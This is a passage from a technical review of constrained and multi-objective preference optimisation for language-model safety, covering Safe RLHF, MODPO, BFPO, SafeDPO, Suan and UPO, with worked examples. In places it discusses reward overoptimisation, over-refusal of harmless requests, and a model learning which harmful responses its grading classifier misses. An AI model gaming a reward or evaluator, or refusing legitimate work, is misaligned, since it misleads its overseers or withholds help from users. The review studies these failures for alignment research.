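| Limit applies to | Multiplier | Unsafe share, original prompts | Unsafe share, harder prompts |
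|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 5.94 for both | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Each prompt | 3.63 and 6.63 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A limit on the average rate of unsafe responses allows the most harm on prompts where an unsafe answer gains the most reward. Harmless prompts in the training set loosen the limit further. If nine prompts in ten have no unsafe response, a 5 per cent average limit allows unsafe responses 50 per cent of the time on the remaining prompts.

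In Safe RLHF, very safe responses can also offset unsafe ones because the very safe responses have costs well below zero. Nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average −3, which meets the limit from the later rounds. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe only if its own cost is at most zero, so the tenth would still count as unsafe.

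Even the average is only an estimate. Five unsafe responses in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 11 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes limits that must hold with high confidence. Such a guarantee would still depend on the cost model being right.

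*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives every training example its own multiplier in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from fixed examples. In the safety task, the model must stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model while assigning a refusal at least a set probability on each unsafe prompt. It must also assign a refusal at most a set probability on each safe prompt, which directly limits over-refusals.

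Limits this strict can be impossible to satisfy, especially if some prompts are mislabelled or unusually hard. The method therefore allows each limit to be violated, with a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. It also adds a quadratic term to the Lagrangian, because the usual multipliers may not lead to a solution when the policy is a neural network.

Hounie and colleagues tested small language models on safety, on choosing when to call a tool, and on ranking passages by relevance and length. The worst violations shrank, and the models largely kept their performance. But the multipliers apply only to the training examples, so whether the limits hold on a new prompt depends on how well the model generalises.

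### Limits on how far to trust a reward

A limit can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One was METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. When they maximised either reward alone, a separate quality score rose at first and then fell. They call the point where quality starts to fall the proxy point, because beyond it the reward is no longer a good proxy for quality.

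The turning points shift when two rewards are correlated, so Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the quality scores from these runs and used its highest point to set the targets for both rewards together. They then trained the policy to meet these targets while staying as close as possible to the original model.

The researchers tried several limits. One required each reward to reach at least its target, and another required it to match the target exactly. In the exact version, a multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. Both did better than PPO with a fixed weighting, even though PPO used the best weighting from ten trial runs. The exact version did slightly better than the other by the end, and it also held up better than PPO when training ran three times as long. A third version, which maximised the rewards while keeping each below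 its target, did worse, probably because training was less stable.

Setting the targets 10 per cent higher or lower reduced quality, and targets found jointly worked better than those found separately. Finding the targets normally took several training runs, but a search that adjusted them during a single run also worked well.

This evidence is limited because quality was an average of automatic measures of wording and diversity, with no human ratings, and the same average helped set the targets. A developer would need repeated human evaluations to find where a real preference reward stops being useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single language-model reward and uses the most conservative of several estimated proxy points, which seems sensible when the estimates are noisy.

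### Solving for the multiplier before training

Updating the policy and the multiplier together can be unstable. If the KL penalty is removed, the three-response example shows why. Any λ below 1 makes the unsafe answer A the best response, and any λ above 1 makes B the best, so the policy jumps between always giving A and never giving it. At exactly 1 the two answers tie, and a policy that gives A 5 per cent of the time scores the same as one that always does. This is one reason why, as Moskovitz and colleagues warn, fixing the multiplier at its optimal value does not guarantee a good result in constrained reinforcement learning generally.

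A KL penalty removes the tie and leaves one best policy for each multiplier, but training is still sensitive to the multiplier when the penalty is weak. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, raising the multiplier λ from 1.0 to 1.3 cuts A's share from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent.

Basic versions of the loop guarantee only that the average over all iterations converges, which is little help to a developer who wants to deploy the last model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates so that the final policy provably converges to the optimum. For policies with a limited set of parameters, such as real language models, the proof guarantees only that the final policy ends up near the optimum.

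Huang and colleagues avoid the loop by calculating the multiplier first. They use a safety score g, for which higher is better, and require the policy to beat the reference model's average ḡ by a margin b. Because the best policy for each λ has a known formula, they can substitute it into the Lagrangian and obtain a function of λ alone:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda\,(g(x,y)-\bar g-b)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

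The right multiplier λ minimises D. The slope of D at a given λ is the amount by which the policy for that λ exceeds the required margin, so when the limit affects the solution, the minimum falls where the policy meets the margin exactly. All the averages are over the reference model's responses, so developers can score a set of samples once, reuse the scores for any margin, and then train the policy once.

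Requiring a policy to improve on the reference model also avoids the need for a fixed zero, because any constant added to a prompt's scores cancels out. But a policy can be much safer than a very unsafe reference model and still not be safe enough.

Huang and colleagues experimented on Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. They scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, calculated multipliers for eight margins, and trained one model per margin with DPO on pairs labelled by the combined score. The measured safety gains were close to the predictions, and the models nearly met their limits. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, these models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than those trained with the other methods tested, including DPO and Safe RLHF.

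GPT-4's judgements are better evidence than the agreement between predicted and measured safety, because the same cost model produced both of those numbers. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the calculation tended to overestimate the multiplier when the required margin was large, probably because small samples contained too few of the very safe responses that such margins depend on.

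A second version replaces the separate reward and cost models with two DPO models, one trained on the helpfulness comparisons and the other on the safety comparisons, and uses their log-probabilities as scores. It did slightly worse than the first, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in those scores.

### Limits set directly from comparisons

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, work with preference probabilities instead of scores. Their method, MOPO, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, chooses one primary objective and sets a minimum for each of the others:

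$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[q_k(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]\ge b_k$$

Here y comes from the policy and y′ from the model that generated the comparison data. The primary preference p might be for helpfulness and q for harmlessness, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. A limit of 0.5 on harmlessness would require the policy's responses to win at least half of their harmlessness comparisons with the other model's responses. This is easier to interpret than a limit on an arbitrary score, but a policy can win most comparisons against harmful responses and still be harmful.

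MOPO gives each secondary objective a multiplier that rises while the policy falls short of that objective's limit. Because the probabilities come from a finite dataset, estimation errors might make the policy appear to meet a limit when it doesn't. MOPO guards against this by applying the limit to a pessimistic estimate, which gives more weight to the responses that do worst on the secondary objective. It then trains the policy to imitate the dataset's responses, weighted by how much more likely the optimal policy would be to produce them.

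The developer doesn't have to know the right minimum in advance. At regular intervals, MOPO sets each limit to a fixed fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved, and also updates the reference model. However, this means the limits can fall over time. If the fraction were 0.9 and a win rate of 0.60 fell to its minimum each time, the limits would be 0.54, then 0.49, then 0.44. A developer with a firm safety requirement would need to keep the limit fixed.

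Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on several open models and used other reward models to score the responses. On the small model phi-1.5, MOPO scored 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness. PARM, a method that takes the user's preferred balance as an input, scored 0.28 and 0.24. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The next table gives the results for three objectives on Zephyr-7B, a larger model.

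| Training | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beat DPO on every objective and avoided the losses in humour and harmlessness that came from training for helpfulness alone. It scored lower than PARM on harmlessness, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use it for safety, although the researchers were not trying to meet a particular safety standard in this test.

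## How can an auxiliary reward enter direct preference optimization?

The DPO loss has no input for a separate reward score, so developers add an auxiliary reward either by putting its margin, the difference in reward between the two responses in a pair, inside the loss or by changing the preference labels. Neither method needs reinforcement learning, but both must handle pairs where the auxiliary reward disagrees with the human preference.

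### A margin inside the loss

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, derived a version of DPO for several rewards, called multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). They start from a weighted sum. Let r_p be the preference reward and r_a the auxiliary reward, with weights w_p and w_a. The best policy for the sum under a KL penalty has the usual form, which they solve for the reward as in DPO:

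$$w_p\,r_p(x,y) + w_a\,r_a(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The comparisons carry information only about r_p, so the next step is to isolate it:

$$r_p(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_p}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - w_a\,r_a(x,y)\right)$$

Within each pair β log Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. Putting the trainable policy in place of π\* gives the loss:

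$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{M - m}{w_p}\right)$$

$$M = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad m = w_a\big(r_a(x,y_w) - r_a(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here M is the policy margin, the chosen response's total reward minus the rejected response's, as implied by the policy's probabilities. The auxiliary margin m is the same difference in auxiliary reward, multiplied by that reward's weight. When m = 0 and w_p = 1, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

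Subtracting m raises the loss when the chosen response also does well on the auxiliary reward, so training pushes harder to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The policy therefore needs a wide gap when both rewards favour the chosen response, but a narrow or even negative gap is enough when they disagree.

The earlier example confirms this. People prefer the thorough unsafe answer A to the partial safe answer B by one point, so they choose A 73 per cent of the time. With a safety weight of 2, the auxiliary margin of A over B is −2. Averaged over people's choices, the loss is lowest when M + 2 = 1, so M is −1. B is then 2.7 times as common as A, the same ratio that the weighted sum gave at that weight.

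Developers calculate m once for each pair, before training the policy, so r_a can be a rule, a classifier or a reward model. Zhou and colleagues also describe how to use MODPO without human comparisons. If a developer labels pairs at random, which implies that people have no preference, the best policy follows the auxiliary reward alone. Zhou and colleagues left testing this idea to later work.

### MODPO's results in 2023

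The safety experiment used 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model on one set of labels, then trained policies on the other set at six weightings. In a controlled version, two existing reward models supplied the labels in place of annotators and scored the results. In that version, MODPO balanced helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. It was generally better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, possibly because reinforcement learning easily leads to refusals, which are safe. With the original labels, and with GPT-3 and GPT-4 as judges, MODPO was only slightly ahead.

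A second experiment combined preferences between long answers with a reward for relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO beat reinforcement learning in all three combinations, but the evaluation used the same reward models as the training.

In the safety experiment, training one policy took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. In the other experiment, it took 9.4 and 34.0 GPU-hours, respectively. These figures are from 2023 and exclude the time spent training reward models. Newer methods such as GRPO have since changed how much compute reinforcement learning needs. With either MODPO or reinforcement learning, a developer has to train another policy to get a different weighting.

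MODPO also did better than training on both sets of comparisons with weighted DPO losses, which is the most obvious way to combine them. Weighting the losses averages people's choice probabilities, whereas weighting the rewards averages scores. Suppose 80 per cent of people find a response more helpful than its rival, but only 2 per cent find it less harmful. With equal weights, training on both losses moves the policy towards preferring that response 41 per cent of the time. Averaging the corresponding scores, 1.39 and −3.89, gives 22 per cent. A policy trained with weighted losses will therefore prefer a response with a clear violation more often.

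### Does the gradient fail when the rewards conflict?

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, object that MODPO cannot properly learn from conflicts. Their argument rests on the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\frac{1}{w_p}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{m - M}{w_p}\right)\nabla_\theta M$$

Here ∇M is the change to the policy that widens its margin fastest. The auxiliary margin m appears only inside the sigmoid, which is always positive, so it can change the size of an update but not its direction. Every pair therefore raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, even if the auxiliary reward is much higher for the rejected one. In that case m is a large negative number, so the sigmoid is close to zero and the pair has almost no effect on the policy.

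In one of their examples, from the public dataset OpenAssistant, the prompt asks for the worst profane words and the chosen response is an irrelevant rant about human stupidity. A developer would probably want training to make that response less likely, but no auxiliary margin can do this using that pair.

The following calculation, which comes from neither paper, suggests that the objection is right about single pairs but not about the loss as a whole. Suppose people prefer response a to response b with probability 0.8, the auxiliary margin of a over b is −3, and w_p is 1. If the data contain both label orders in those proportions, the average loss is

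$$-0.8\,\log \sigma(M + 3) \;-\; 0.2\,\log \sigma(-M - 3)$$

where M is now the policy margin of a over b. The minimum is where σ(M + 3) equals 0.8, so M is log 4 − 3, or about −1.6. This is exactly the intended compromise, because people's preference is worth log 4, or about 1.4 points, and the auxiliary reward takes away 3.

The nearly vanishing gradient helps produce this answer. At the start of training M is zero, so a pair that a won has a weight of 0.047 and a pair that b won has a weight of 0.953. Multiplying each weight by how often that outcome occurs gives a push of 0.038 towards a and 0.191 towards b. The minority labels therefore move the policy about five times as strongly as the majority labels, in the direction the auxiliary reward favours.

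But most datasets have one label per pair. If a won the only comparison, the second term disappears and the remaining loss keeps falling as M grows. Training therefore keeps pushing the policy towards a, though the first updates are less than a tenth as strong as in ordinary DPO. The objection holds here because a single label, taken literally, means that people would always choose a. That implies an infinite lead in preference reward, which no finite auxiliary reward can outweigh.

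A neural network can recover some of the missing labels from similar pairs. If people chose the safer response in a fifth of comparable pairs, that fifth gets large updates, and the policy may generalise from it. Something like this probably happened in the BeaverTails experiment, where changing the weights moved the policies along a front. This generalisation can't happen if people almost always prefer the response that the auxiliary reward penalises.

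A developer who has a preference reward model can also use it to supply the missing labels directly. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called C-DPO that relabels pairs according to the helpfulness reward minus a weighted cost. In the calculation above, b should win 83 per cent of the time, and drawing labels at random with that probability would lead DPO to the right compromise. Always labelling the response with the higher total as the winner would push the policy towards b without limit. Both ways of labelling require the developer to train the reward model that DPO was meant to make unnecessary.

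### A target for each pair

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, avoid the runaway by giving every pair a finite target. Their method, BFPO, needs a label for which response is more helpful and a label of safe or unsafe for each response. Writing y_h for the more helpful response and y_u for the less helpful one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BFPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_u \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x)} - \frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{2}, \qquad t = \tfrac{3}{2}\,s_h - \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_u - \alpha$$

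where s is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The constant α shifts all the targets down together.

| Which response is safe? | Target t with α = 0 | Target t with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the more helpful one | 1.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 |
| Only the less helpful one | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last row, helpfulness and safety conflict. The target is negative, so training makes the safe but less helpful response more likely relative to the other. MODPO can only shrink the update from such a pair. The squared loss also pulls the policy back if it overshoots the target, which neither DPO nor MODPO does on a single labelled pair.

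The targets don't reflect how much more helpful one response is than another. They can also be inconsistent with each other. In the earlier example, with no shift, the unsafe answer A should be 0.5 below both the safe answer B and the refusal C, which would make B and C equal, but B should also be 1 above C. Minimizing the squared loss gives a compromise between these targets. If the data contain each pair equally often and τ is 1, the shares of A, B and C are 22.3, 51.3 and 26.4 per cent. With α at 0.5, they are 15.4, 49.3 and 35.3 per cent, so the shift reduces unsafe answers and increases refusals.

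### The product reward and the sign of the shift

Zhang and colleagues prove that BFPO without a shift has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on a product of safety and helpfulness. Applying the general relation between the constants in their appendix gives the reward for any shift:

$$g(x,y) = \big(p_{\text{safe}}(x,y) + E_s - 2\alpha\big)\big(p_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Here p_safe is the probability that the response is safe, E_s is the average of p_safe over the policy's responses, and p_help is the probability that the response is more helpful than another response from the policy. The proof assumes that the policy itself generates the pairs. In practice the pairs come mostly from public datasets, so the equivalence is approximate.

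Without the shift, this formula can give an unsafe response a higher reward than a safe one. Suppose 80 per cent of the policy's responses are safe and α is zero. An unsafe response that always wins on helpfulness gets 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, while a safe response that never wins gets 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. The target for that pair favours the safe response, but its reward is lower because it loses so heavily to all the other safe responses. With α at 0.5, the unsafe response gets −0.3 and the safe one gets 0.4. At that setting, unsafe responses always score zero or below, and safe ones zero or above.

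The paper's description of the shift seems to contain a sign error. The main text says that a negative α is useful, but the formula subtracts α, so a negative value would raise the targets. At −0.5, for example, a conflict would get a target of 0, and the more helpful of two unsafe responses would get a positive target. The appendix restricts α to values between 0 and 1, and the main experiments use 0.5, so α should be positive. The word "negative" probably refers to the effect on the targets.

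### How much the targets helped

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general helpfulness dataset, and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset used for Safe RLHF. They treated every UltraFeedback response as safe. They compared BFPO with methods including identity preference optimization (IPO), which also uses a squared loss but gives every pair the same positive target. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and, for prompts meant to elicit harmful text, the share of responses that a classifier judged harmless.

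| Training | AlpacaEval | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0% | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| DPO, both datasets | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO, both datasets | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, weighted sum | 10.8% | 64.9% |
| BFPO | 13.3% | 95.2% |

BFPO was nearly as safe as the model trained only on safety data and far more helpful. Most of its lead over DPO on both datasets probably comes from the squared loss, because IPO used the same labels as DPO and was 50 points safer. BFPO's 5.5-point lead over IPO depended on the shift and on drawing half of each batch from each dataset. Without either, BFPO scored 88.8 per cent for harmlessness and 15.6 per cent on AlpacaEval, so the new targets alone improved helpfulness and left safety about the same as IPO's.

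The remaining differences may be partly noise. A larger shift should make the model safer, but BFPO scored 92.9 per cent for harmlessness with no shift and 87.4 per cent with α at 0.1. With LoRA fine-tuning, which uses less computing power because it trains only small matrices added to the model, BFPO's lead over IPO in harmlessness was only 0.8 points.

Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 raised harmlessness from 95.2 to 96.7 per cent but, as expected, cut the AlpacaEval win rate, from 13.3 to 7.2 per cent. None of the benchmarks measured over-refusal directly, so it is unclear how much of this drop came from refusing. The reinforcement learning result is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because the researchers suspect that the public reward model they used did not score good and bad responses differently enough.

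A further experiment started from Zephyr-7B, a chat model already trained with DPO. Zhang and colleagues had it answer 9,000 harmful prompts twice each and kept about 1,500 that drew harmful responses. A classifier labelled the responses for safety, and a ranking model labelled them for helpfulness. Training on this small set with BFPO raised harmlessness from 62.9 to 88.8 per cent, compared with 74.4 for DPO and 72.8 for IPO, and BFPO also had the highest AlpacaEval score. BFPO's lead was larger than in the first experiment, perhaps because conflicts are more common in such data. But the same classifier labelled the training responses and graded the results, so some of the gain could come from the model learning which harmful responses the classifier misses.

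### Swapping the label

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, handle conflicts more simply. They keep a pair if the more helpful response is safe. If only the less helpful response is safe, they swap the labels so that it becomes the chosen one. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. They then train with the DPO loss and an optional margin Δ, which applies only when a safe response beats an unsafe one:

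$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(M - \Delta\big)$$

Apart from the swap, this has the same form as MODPO with a preference weight of 1 and a safety reward of 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones. Nguyen and colleagues derive both the margin and the swap from a reward that subtracts a penalty C for unsafe responses. They notice, as Badrinath and colleagues did for MODPO, that the safety term changes the size of each update but not its direction. With a penalty of 30, an unswapped conflict pair starts with a weight of about 10⁻¹³, so the policy learns almost nothing from it. A penalty that large should reverse people's preference anyway, so they reverse the label directly and use a moderate penalty as the margin.

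The swap assumes that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a violation. Kim and colleagues prove that the ideal policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, as long as the reference model gives safe responses some minimum probability for every prompt. The margin doesn't change this optimum. Because the safe response is always preferred in a mixed pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, whatever the value of Δ. A larger margin only keeps the updates large for longer, which matters because real training stops well short of the optimum.

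In the earlier example, the ideal SafeDPO policy never gives the unsafe answer A. It gives the safe answer B 73.1 per cent of the time and the refusal C 26.9 per cent. A weighted sum approaches these shares as the safety weight grows without limit. Swapping the labels removes the need to choose a weight, but a developer can no longer accept a mild violation for a large gain in helpfulness. BFPO's conflict targets, by contrast, are finite, so the chosen τ still limits how far the policy moves.

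Discarding pairs with two unsafe responses also loses information. The policy isn't directly trained away from either response, and it can't learn which is less harmful. BFPO with a positive shift at least makes the more helpful of the two less likely, on the view that detailed harmful advice is worse than vague harmful advice.

### Safety at the price of refusals

SafeDPO appears to achieve its main aim. Kim and colleagues report on their conference poster that nearly 100 per cent of responses on PKU-SafeRLHF were safe, but that the method made models more conservative. It worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters and needed neither a reward model nor a cost model.

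The choice of margin matters more in practice than the proof implies. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight penalties from 5 to 50 in BSO, their variant of SafeDPO, on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. A penalty of 30 gave the best balance between helpfulness and safety. Smaller penalties left the model less safe, and penalties of 40 or more reduced helpfulness without making it safer. BSO also gives more weight to pairs in which a safe response beats an unsafe one. It outscored SafeDPO on both helpfulness and safety on this model and on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A modest increase in weight worked best, and a large one sharply reduced both scores.

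An outside comparison suggests that over-refusal is a problem for DPO-style safety training generally. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained base models from eight families to follow instructions, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO, IPO or SafeDPO. On average, DPO and SafeDPO made the models very resistant to harmful requests, but also made them refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers. IPO largely avoided these problems but made the models only slightly safer.

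This ranking reverses the one in the BFPO experiment, where IPO was much safer than DPO. The difference may come from the data and settings. Zhang and colleagues mixed in general helpfulness data, which seems to have overwhelmed the safety data under DPO, and their small τ gave IPO a large target. Cherednichenko and Klypa used only the safety dataset for this stage, with each method's default settings. Developers should therefore be cautious about choosing a loss based on either result.

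Cherednichenko and Klypa propose Suan, a loss with a margin of the opposite sign to SafeDPO's, so the training signal weakens sooner once the chosen response is ahead. A separate penalty keeps the probability of both responses close to the reference model's. Suan came close to DPO on safety, with fewer refusals and better answers. They tuned Suan's settings but left the other methods at their defaults, which favours Suan. On Llama-3.1, however, they also varied β for Suan, DPO and SafeDPO, and Suan had fewer over-refusals and better answers at every value they tried.

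### Responses outside the pairs

The separate penalty in Suan addresses a weakness shared by losses that use margins or altered labels. These losses depend only on the gap between two responses, so they can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. If the chosen response becomes ten times rarer and the rejected one a hundred times rarer, the loss falls as much as if the chosen response had stayed equally likely and the rejected one had become ten times rarer. When Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked a Gemma-2 model during training, the probability of the chosen responses fell markedly under both DPO and SafeDPO.

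The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not appear in the data. In the earlier example, if the pairs compare only the unsafe answer A with the safe answer B, training could make both less likely and the refusal C more likely. The auxiliary margins would not counteract this, because the developer calculates them only for responses in the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the reward functions would score C whenever the policy produced it.

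## What changes when the auxiliary reward has its own term in the loss?

An auxiliary reward with its own term in the loss can make a response more likely even if people rejected it. A margin can't do this, because it only resizes the update from each comparison. Badrinath and colleagues raised this objection to MODPO and proposed Unified Preference Optimization (UPO) as the alternative. The method first appeared under another name in *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (2024), and the final version came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

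### How much can comparisons specify?

The case for a separate reward starts with the number of comparisons a developer needs to teach a model to rank every possible response to a prompt correctly. Three responses have six possible orders, and in the worst case each comparison rules out no more than half of the remaining orders, so the developer may need three comparisons. A thousand responses may need at least 8,530. In general, n responses need on the order of n log n comparisons, and the developer has to repeat them for every prompt. A reward function can represent any ranking at once, for example by scoring each response as 1 divided by its rank.

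The argument assumes that the developer already has the correct reward function. Scoring responses by rank requires knowing the ranks, and learning such a function exactly from comparisons would take just as many comparisons. A trained classifier avoids this problem by generalising from a limited set of examples, but so does a policy trained with DPO. The argument is better suited to scores that a developer can easily compute for any text, such as reading level. Even then, the developer could use the formula to label as many comparison pairs as needed.

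A stronger argument is that comparisons don't record how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm trained only on comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the wording of two harmless answers. The second wins on two of the three prompts, though the first is far more valuable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that comparisons may still be enough to find a nearly optimal model, and that researchers can calculate how much is lost.

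A full ranking would not solve this problem. Rewards of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 rank three responses in the same order as rewards of 3, 2 and 1, but UPO produces different policies from them because it uses the size of the gaps between rewards.

Whitfill and Slocum's own remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and annotators reported that each took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. Their version of DPO uses the amount as a target for the policy margin, much as BFPO uses its safety labels. People can therefore supply the missing information, and a developer needs an automatic score only for aims that people can't judge or that the developer doesn't want them to judge.

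### A second term made of weighted imitation

UPO starts from the usual objective with the two rewards added together. Let A(x, y) be the auxiliary advantage, which is the response's auxiliary reward R(x, y) minus V(x), the reward to expect for that prompt. With a weight of α on the advantage, the best policy under a KL penalty splits into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{aux}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_p(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{aux}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha A(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

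An ordinary preference loss optimises the policy π_θ for the preference reward r_p. A second term penalises KL(π_aux‖π_θ), which pulls π_θ towards π_aux, the best policy for the auxiliary reward alone.

Computing that divergence would normally require samples from π_aux, which nobody has. But π_aux is only the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(αA/β) and rescaled. A developer can therefore take responses that already exist and give each one that weight:

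$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} \;-\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\!\big(\alpha A(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The second term, scaled by γ, is a supervised fine-tuning loss that weights some examples more than others. It uses both the chosen and the rejected responses in the dataset 𝒟.

This step makes two approximations. It treats the responses in a public dataset as samples from the reference model, which they are not. It also drops the constant that rescales π_aux. Because that constant differs between prompts, dropping it changes how much each prompt counts.

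A small network on top of the language model, called a value head, estimates V(x). It learns by expectile regression, which multiplies the squared error by τ when the actual reward is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. If a prompt's responses score 0.9 and 0.2 equally often, τ = 0.5 gives their mean, 0.55, and τ = 0.9 gives 0.83. A higher τ raises V(x), which shrinks both responses' weights by the same factor. The prompt then counts for less, but the term still favours the same response.

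The exponential weighting is an older reinforcement learning technique, usually called advantage-weighted regression, that developers still use for language models. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to ask users useful questions, applies it to sets of questions written in advance. It computes the advantages by normalising rewards within each set, as GRPO does, so it needs no value head.

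### Two responses, two positive weights

For the prompt whose responses score 0.9 and 0.2, with V at 0.55, the advantages are 0.35 and −0.35. With α/β at 5, as in Badrinath and colleagues' experiments, the weights are e^1.75 = 5.75 and e^−1.75 = 0.17, so the better response counts 33 times as much as the other. If these were the only two possible responses, training on the likelihood term alone would converge to a probability of 97.1 per cent for the better one and 2.9 per cent for the other.

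Both weights are exponentials and therefore positive, so the term never directly lowers the probability of a poor response. That probability falls only because the better response gains more and the probabilities must add up to one.

This is a weakness when a prompt has no good response in the data. If both responses scored 0.2 and the value head predicted that score, both advantages would be zero and both weights would be 1, so the policy would learn to imitate two bad answers at full strength. With a fixed baseline of 0.9 in place of V(x), each weight would be only 0.03.

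Other studies suggest that lowering the probability of some responses matters. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that methods generally do better if they do this or train on the policy's own samples than if they only imitate fixed data. *wd1* (2025) found that, for diffusion language models, weighted imitation worked better with a term that penalises low-advantage responses. UPO's preference loss lowers the probability of the responses that people disliked, so when people preferred the unsafe response, it lowers the probability of the safe one.

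The likelihood term therefore has to outweigh the preference loss on such a pair. For the preference loss, Badrinath and colleagues mostly used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. Suppose people chose a response that scores 0.2 over one that scores 0.9. With β = 0.1, KTO's first update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, each with a gradient of size 0.025. With γ = 0.5, UPO's formula adds an upward gradient of 2.88 for the rejected response and 0.09 for the chosen one, so the rejected response's log-probability rises instead of falling.

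The auxiliary term is much weaker in the appendix's code, which divides each log-probability by the response's length. For responses of 100 tokens, the additions shrink to 0.029 for the safe response and 0.001 for the unsafe one. The net force is 0.026 towards the unsafe response and 0.004 towards the safe one, so the first update still favours the response that people chose. It would favour the safe one only if the responses were shorter than about 56 tokens. KTO's force weakens as the gap between the two responses widens, while the weights in the auxiliary term stay fixed, so the balance may shift later in training.

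### Does the sum reach the intended policy?

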